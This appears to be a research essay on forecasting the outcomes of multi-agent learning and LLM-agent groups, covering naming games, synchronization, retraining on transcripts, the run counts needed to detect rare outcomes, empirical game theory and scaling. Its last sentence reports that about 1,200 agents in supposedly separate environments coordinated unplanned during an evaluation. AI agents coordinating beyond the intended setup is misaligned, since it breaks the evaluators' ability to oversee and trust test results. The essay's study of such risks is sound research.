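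A designer can change a group's outcome without changing the models. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) describes 432 naming games run with Gemini 2.0 Flash on eight networks of 16 agents. Every agent had three neighbours. Four networks were decentralised, with short paths between agents, and four were centralised, with longer paths or tightly connected clusters.

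When agents remembered ten interactions instead of two, decentralised networks took longer to settle (615 pairwise interactions instead of 419), but centralised ones settled sooner (190 instead of 926). The clusters in these faster centralised groups had settled on different conventions rather than agreeing on one word, and longer memories helped preserve those conventions.

Measuring only how often pairs matched could miss this division. When agents remembered ten interactions, pairs matched 89% of the time in centralised networks and 85% in decentralised ones, even though the centralised networks kept more competing conventions.

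Fictitious play, in which an agent responds to the average of its partners' past choices, described the agents' decisions better than a simple reinforcement learning rule. To check whether the result depended on Gemini, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert showed 240 of the recorded memories to two other models, which made the same choice about 95% of the time. Groups of those models might still settle on a different word, because small differences in how agents respond to a mismatch can determine the outcome.

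The wording of the prompt can matter too. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) placed 17 agents on a circle. At each step, every agent read a description of the others' relative positions and chose to advance, move back or stay. The agents were not told to gather in one place. For some groups the description consisted of six summary numbers, and for others it was a histogram with 24 position ranges.

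GPT-5.4 mini agents gathered in all six runs with the summary and in none with histograms, at both movement sizes tested. At the larger movement size, Claude agents did the opposite, gathering in all six runs with either of two histogram formats and in none with the summary. The starting positions and movement rules were the same throughout.

The summary contains less information than the histogram, so wording alone may not explain the difference. Ezaki and colleagues therefore gave GPT the same summary numbers in a table or surrounded by irrelevant text. Both changes altered its action probabilities, but the experiment did not test whether they would also change the state a group settles into.

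Ezaki and colleagues also measured how single agents respond when all the others are in one cluster. With both kinds of description, Claude tended to move towards the cluster, but its groups gathered reliably only with histograms. A few measurements of individual behaviour can therefore give the wrong forecast, because a group passes through many arrangements that those measurements don't cover.

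### When transcripts become training data

None of these studies trained a model on its own transcripts, but we can work out what would happen in simple cases. Suppose a developer trains a model on every choice it made in a naming game, together with the exact prompt that led to each choice. The model then learns to imitate its own responses, so its behavior stays the same apart from sampling error.

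Training without the prompts has a much larger effect. About 98% of the 100-agent GPT-4o groups settled on "African". If a developer trained the model only on the words agents chose at the end of these games, without the preceding memories, the convention would become part of the weights, and the model would choose "African" about 98% of the time even with an empty memory.

A developer might instead keep the prompts but use only the successful rounds. If two agents with empty memories each choose M with probability p, the share of M among their matching choices is

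p′ = p²/(p² + (1 − p)²)

If the developer retrains the model to choose M with probability p′ and repeats the process, p moves towards 1 from any start above 1/2 and towards 0 from any start below it. From Llama 3.1's initial 50.8%, p would exceed 99% after eight cycles. Learning from the points under the replicator dynamic gives the same two attractors and the same separatrix at 1/2.

This calculation covers only the first choice. Retraining would also change the responses to the other 1,364 memories, and because all the responses depend on the same weights, changing one could change others. Those responses would affect which word the next group settles on, and therefore the next set of training data.

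## Experiments on small systems as forecasts for larger ones

A developer may be able to afford only one training run of a large multi-agent system. Small systems are cheap enough to train hundreds of times, so the developer can observe which states they settle into and use the results to forecast where the large system will settle. How far to trust such a forecast depends on how well the method did in earlier tests and on what changes as the system grows.

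### A forecast that can fail

The developer fixes the payoffs, the learning rule, its settings and the distribution of starting states. A reduced model, such as the replicator dynamic or a table of measured responses, then gives a list of attractors and a probability for each. Before training starts, the developer records these probabilities and a rule for deciding which attractor a run has reached. After training, the developer scores the forecast against a simple baseline, such as predicting that every run will reach the most common outcome.

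For two replicator learners in the Stag Hunt with evenly spread starting points, the forecast is that 16.1% of runs will reach all-stag. One way to score this forecast is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result (1 if a run reaches all-stag, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. If 16.1% of runs do reach all-stag, the forecast scores 0.135. Always predicting hare would score 0.161, and giving both outcomes equal chances would score 0.25.

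The forecast barely beats the hare baseline because it gives every run the same probability. A forecaster who knew each run's starting policies could use the separatrix to predict almost every run correctly. The record should therefore state what information the forecast uses. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026) makes this distinction for groups of language models by comparing forecasts made from the initial state with forecasts made after observing some rounds. It uses proper scoring rules. These rules, which include the Brier score, give forecasters the best expected score when they state the probabilities they believe.

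Fitting finished runs is a much weaker test of a model than forecasting new ones, because the modeller can adjust the model until it matches. Forecasting runs under new conditions is a stronger test than forecasting more runs under the same conditions.

In a test reported in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026), experimenters recorded how language-model agents responded to one another in a group without adversaries. They used these records and a mean-field equation to forecast the honest agents' average response after two, four or five committed adversaries joined. The criterion for success was that at least two of the three measured averages fall within 0.05 of the forecast. The forecast agreed with how often the agents chose each action. A forecast based on single agents did worse in one scenario, overestimating the average response by 0.18 even without adversaries.

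### How many runs a forecast needs

If each run independently reaches an attractor with probability p, the chance that n runs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To see the attractor at least once with 95% probability, a developer needs

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p)

runs, rounded up:

| Share of runs that reach the attractor | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

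The same formula gives the largest share an attractor could plausibly have after n runs that never reach it, which is about 3/n for large n. After 100 such runs, the share could still be as high as 3%. After eight, a common number of seeds in the language-model experiments, it could be as high as 31%.

A share p estimated from n runs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). In the experiments of Piche and colleagues, six of eight language-model runs became cooperative, which gives an estimate of 75% with a standard error of 15 percentage points. Telling two reduced models apart can take many more runs. For example, the stag basin covers 16.1% of the square under the replicator dynamic and 12.5% under plain gradient learning, so it takes about 400 runs for the difference to equal two standard errors.

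Rare harmful outcomes are hard to rule out by sampling. A developer needs about 3,000 runs without a given outcome to be 95% confident that it occurs in less than 0.1% of runs. At a rate of 0.1%, the outcome would still occur about ten times if 10,000 groups of agents later ran under the same conditions. The calculation assumes that the test runs are independent and that their starting conditions come from the same distribution as those of the real runs. Even a large number of runs with the same pretrained weights doesn't show what would happen with different weights.

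A reduced model can shorten the search by suggesting where to start runs. Suppose it predicts that a harmful basin lies in a region containing 1% of the starting states, and one in ten runs from that region reaches the harmful attractor. The attractor's overall share is then at least 0.1%. Starting runs only in that region gives a 95% chance of seeing the attractor within 29 runs, compared with up to 2,995 runs with random starts. This method works only for basins that someone already suspects.

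### Reducing a large game to a few strategies

A neural network has too many possible policies to list in a payoff table. Researchers using empirical game-theoretic analysis instead choose a few representative policies, estimate the payoffs by having them play one another, and study the resulting small game. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys more than twenty years of the method's use in auctions, markets, recreational games and cybersecurity.

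*Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) explains that the reduced game has the same players as the original, but each player chooses a whole policy or style of play. In poker, the strategies might be "aggressive", "tight" and "passive". If the players are interchangeable, only the number using each strategy matters, so six players with three strategies need 28 table entries instead of 3⁶ = 729.

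Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, worked out how errors in the estimated payoffs affect the equilibria. If every estimate is within ε of the true payoff, then at a Nash equilibrium of the estimated game, no player can gain more than 2ε in the true game by switching to another strategy in the table. The factor of two arises because the estimates can make the equilibrium strategy look better than it is by ε and an alternative look worse by ε. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the number of samples per profile that guarantees this accuracy with probability 1 − δ is

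n = ln(2/(1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m)))/(2ε²)

where m is the number of payoffs in the table.

Guaranteeing accurate payoff estimates can require a very large number of samples. Tuyls and colleagues analysed a small version of poker called Leduc, with three policies per player and payoffs between −13 and 13. They sampled each profile (combination of policies) 100 times, but would have needed 886,000 samples of each to guarantee an error below 0.05 with 95% probability. By the same formula, 100 samples guarantee only that the error is below 4.7, which is large given that the estimated payoffs all lie between −6.10 and 1.06. The formula covers the worst case, so the actual errors were probably much smaller.

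The preference graph connects a bound on equilibria to attractors, which the bound doesn't directly identify. If the two payoffs behind every arrow differ by more than 2ε, every arrow in the estimated graph points the right way, so the sinks are correct. In potential games without ties and in zero-sum games, these sinks also give the right attractors for the replicator dynamic.

The Go program AlphaGo shows how this condition can fail in practice. Tuyls and colleagues compared versions that used different combinations of simulated games (rollouts), a value network and a policy network. In one three-strategy game, the replicator dynamic led to the version with rollouts and a policy network, which had beaten one of its two rivals in 61% of 65 games. If the two were equally strong, a result at least that lopsided would occur about 8% of the time, so there is some doubt about the predicted attractor.

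### When the table omits a strategy

More samples can't correct for a strategy missing from the payoff table. In the AlphaGo data, the version with only a value network beat the version with only a policy network. In a game with just these two strategies, the only attractor is a population using only the value-network version. Tuyls and colleagues then added Zen, an older commercial Go program, which beat the value-network version but lost to the policy-network version. This made a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and the replicator dynamic circled a mixed equilibrium instead of converging to the value-network version.

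Adding the full version of AlphaGo, which beat all the others, would change the prediction again, because every mixed starting state would then lead to that version. The attractors found in an empirical game therefore depend on which strategies it includes, and training can produce policies that nobody thought to add.

Policy-space response oracles, the method that produced the poker policies, reduces this risk by repeatedly training a new policy against a mixture of the opponents' existing policies and adding it to the table. A developer can check a forecast similarly by training a new agent against the predicted profile. If the new agent earns more than the agent it replaces, the profile is not a Nash equilibrium of the full game. If it doesn't, the profile may still not be an equilibrium, because training may have missed a better policy.

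### What α-Rank measures

α-Rank, a method from Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, ranks the strategies in an empirical game by the share of time that evolving populations spend using them. Each player's role has a population of m individuals, who normally all use the same strategy. Occasionally one individual tries another strategy, which either spreads through the population or dies out before the next such mutation. If the new strategy changes the payoff by Δ, it takes over with probability

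(1 − exp(−αΔ))/(1 − exp(−mαΔ))

or 1/m if Δ is zero. The parameter α determines how strongly individuals favour higher payoffs. These probabilities define a Markov chain over the pure strategy profiles, and α-Rank reports the long-run share of time at each. The computation takes polynomial time in the number of profiles. Omidshafiei and colleagues applied it to AlphaGo, its successor AlphaZero, simulated football and poker.

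When α is very large, the populations almost never accept a change that lowers their payoff, so the chain spends nearly all its time in sinks of the preference graph. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) stresses that the chain matches the sinks only in the limit of infinite α, and that in practice the payoffs are usually estimates. An estimation error that reverses an arrow in the graph can change the whole ranking.

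The ranking also doesn't give basin probabilities. In the two-learner Stag Hunt, the ratio of time at all-stag to time at all-hare is exp(−2α(m − 1)). With α = 0.1 and m = 50, the populations spend about 0.006% of their time at all-stag, although its basin covers 16.1% of the square. Like stochastic stability, α-Rank describes the very long run, so basin probabilities are the better forecast for a training run that settles once and then stops.

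### More agents

A system can grow by adding agents, adding actions or states, using larger models, or training for longer. Convergence theory covers adding agents and training for longer, but only under certain conditions.

The mean-field limit is the theory for larger groups. If the agents are interchangeable and their random choices are independent, a group of N agents typically stays within about 1/√N of the path given by the mean-field equation over any fixed period. The equation can still predict the wrong outcome for a small group, which is why Flint and colleagues found critical group sizes. Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025) note in *Collective cooperative intelligence* that researchers use several versions of the mean-field approach, mainly to prove convergence, but have not yet reconciled them or properly extended them to agents that differ from one another.

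Copies of one language model may violate the independence assumption. If the agents' choices have variance σ² and every pair has correlation c, the variance of the group average is

σ²[c + (1 − c)/N]

which never falls below cσ². With c = 0.1, the average of a million agents still fluctuates about a third as much as a single agent. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives an example of how similar such agents can be: when 30 copies of a model started building a game at the same time, 18 created a code branch with the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

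An agent's response can also depend on the size of its group. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which language models followed a given majority less strongly in larger groups. A response curve measured in a group of ten would then be wrong for a group of a thousand. Most earlier tests let every agent meet every other, whereas in a network an agent's connections determine what it sees.

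Results also changed with group size in an Anthropic experiment in which groups of 10 to 80 agents each spent 12 hours building a text-based game. Larger groups got a smaller share of their proposed code changes into the shared program, and the decline was steep for two of the five models tested. No theory predicted how steep it would be.

### More actions and states

Adding actions can create or destroy attractors, as adding Zen did, so no general theorem extends a forecast from a small set of actions to a larger one. If the forecast is a strict Nash equilibrium, it remains an attractor of the replicator dynamic exactly when every new action earns its player strictly less than the equilibrium action against the others' equilibrium strategies. Checking this requires testing each new action only against the predicted outcome, not filling in the whole payoff table. But the check doesn't determine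 whether the new actions create other attractors or shrink the predicted one's basin.

A policy that works well in the environmental states tested may fail when a larger system adds new ones. Barfuss and colleagues suggest reducing a complex environment to a few important states instead of a single payoff table, which would preserve some of the effect of current actions on later payoffs.

### Larger models

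No convergence theory covers how the outcome of joint training changes as models become larger or more capable, so these forecasts rest entirely on extrapolation. Anthropic's experiments with fixed-weight models suggest that extrapolating is risky. Groups of 80 agents using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 code changes, respectively, but completed few of them. Groups using Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview completed most of theirs, but mainly by having each agent work on its own files. Only agents using Sonnet 5 worked on shared files and still had a high completion rate. These models differ in training as well as capability, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

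Testing a model alone also doesn't reliably predict how well a group of agents running it will perform. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to choose between two options and gave each agent only some of the relevant facts. The facts that all four agents had favored the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so in about 85% of episodes, and groups of the other models in 17% to 36%.

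### Longer training

Stochastic approximation describes where noisy learning can end if its steps shrink at a suitable rate, but not how long learning takes. A short run can therefore be misleading. In a two-agent example from Barfuss and colleagues, two learning paths appeared to converge after about 180 steps, stayed nearly still for more than 200 steps, and then moved to very different strategies. They had started close to the separatrix and passed near a saddle.

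Equations can show how long such a pause will last. Near a saddle, the learners' distance from it eventually grows as exp(λt), where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the linearised learning dynamics. In the two-learner Stag Hunt, λ is 0.75 at the saddle. A pair that starts 0.001 away in the unstable direction takes about ln(100)/0.75 = 6.1 units of time to move 0.1 away, or about 610 updates at a learning rate of 0.01.

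### A pre-registered agent economy

*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, July 2026) reports one of the few forecasts of language-model groups with public, pre-registered predictions. It is a preprint by a single independent researcher. Qian published the predictions and the thresholds for success before running the experiments, which used Claude Opus 4.8 and cost $138.76. The agents' weights stayed fixed throughout.

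In the first experiment, agents received different clues about a hidden state and bet against one another, with the winners sharing the pool. Theory predicts that the difference between two agents' rates of wealth growth equals the difference in how much information they have. The largest error was 0.046 nats, just within the allowed 0.05 (a fair coin flip carries 0.69 nats of information). The test is less demanding than it may seem because Qian calculated both differences from the agents' stated probabilities, and they are automatically equal if those probabilities are correct.

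Another prediction was that better-informed agents would end up richer. The agents ranked as predicted in four of five markets, which met the threshold, and the best-informed agent took at least 99.9% of the wealth in all five. But the prediction that two agents with identical information would end up equally rich failed, holding in only two of the four markets that Qian could score. The agents tended to bet everything, so a single unlucky difference between their bets could permanently ruin one of them.

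The second experiment tested a mean-field law. Twenty agents repeatedly chose among 16 positions. Position 0, the target, paid a bonus γ. The other rewards rose to a peak of 12g at position 12, where g sets the steepness of the slope, and agents earned an extra 1 for matching their neighbours. If V is the variance of the agents' positions, the law predicts that their average distance from the target is proportional to

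Vg/γ

The law applies only if the agents stay spread out, and they didn't. Qian ran nine combinations of g and γ with eight seeds each, and the variance fell below the preset minimum in all 72 runs. The official verdict was therefore that the experiment could not test the law.

The groups instead gathered in one place. When γ was larger than 12g, all 20 agents went to the target in every run. When it was smaller, most groups gathered at or near the reward peak. With γ = 6 and 12g = 8.4, seven groups did so and one ended almost exactly at the target. A baseline in which everyone goes to the position with the highest payoff matches the majority outcome in all nine combinations. But Qian identified this pattern after the runs, so it still needs to be tested on new ones. With eight seeds per combination, even a unanimous result is compatible with a second attractor that draws up to 31% of runs.

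Qian concludes that interventions on such groups either switch the attractor or do nothing. Part of the evidence is a comparison in which raising γ by 0.5 had no clear effect, while lowering g by 0.5 moved all eight groups to the target. But the two changes were very unequal, since lowering g reduced the peak reward by 6.

An earlier version of the experiment used a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its agents stayed scattered almost evenly over the 16 positions in all nine conditions. Someone forecasting from that model would have predicted that incentives have no effect, but the groups of Claude agents responded to them so strongly that they all gathered in one place.

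### The case for larger experiments

Barfuss and colleagues propose combining simulations of learning agents with the mathematics of complex systems. In a five-part programme, they would investigate which details of a learning algorithm matter for the group, when abrupt transitions and multiple stable outcomes occur, how more sophisticated reasoning affects learning, how cooperation arises in large and varied groups, and which environments support it.

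Barfuss and colleagues' main example is a game in which two agents share an environment that may collapse if they defect. At each discount factor they tested, the researchers solved the learning equations from 250 random starts. Below about 0.7, every start led to defection, and above about 0.85, every start led to cooperation. In between, both outcomes were stable. A developer who ran experiments only at 0.5 and 0.6 would see only defection, while the equations show where the outcome changes. Barfuss and colleagues think it highly likely that similar transitions occur in much larger systems, but they list the conditions for this as an open question.

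Society-scale experiments would study large populations of the models that developers plan to deploy, with tools, shared resources and many different tasks. The argument for them is that reduced models leave out details that may matter, and nobody can include an effect they haven't thought of. A large experiment can reveal such an effect, and researchers can then build a small model to explain it.

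Cost is the main obstacle. Researchers who can afford only five runs can miss an outcome that occurs in 45% of runs, and they cover few of the possible starting conditions. Realism can also conflict with safety, because agents with real internet access can do damage. Someone then has to read and interpret millions of messages, probably with the help of other models.

Developers would make better use of a limited budget by running a series of experiments of increasing size. They could use groups of 10 and 20 agents to forecast the behaviour of groups of 40, record the forecast and measure the error, then repeat the process for groups of 80 and 160. If the error stays small at every step, developers can trust the next forecast more, although a bifurcation could still occur just beyond the largest size tested. Developers already need forecasts for much larger groups. *Brief independent investigation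 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents in supposedly separate environments had coordinated during an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026, although no one had planned it.
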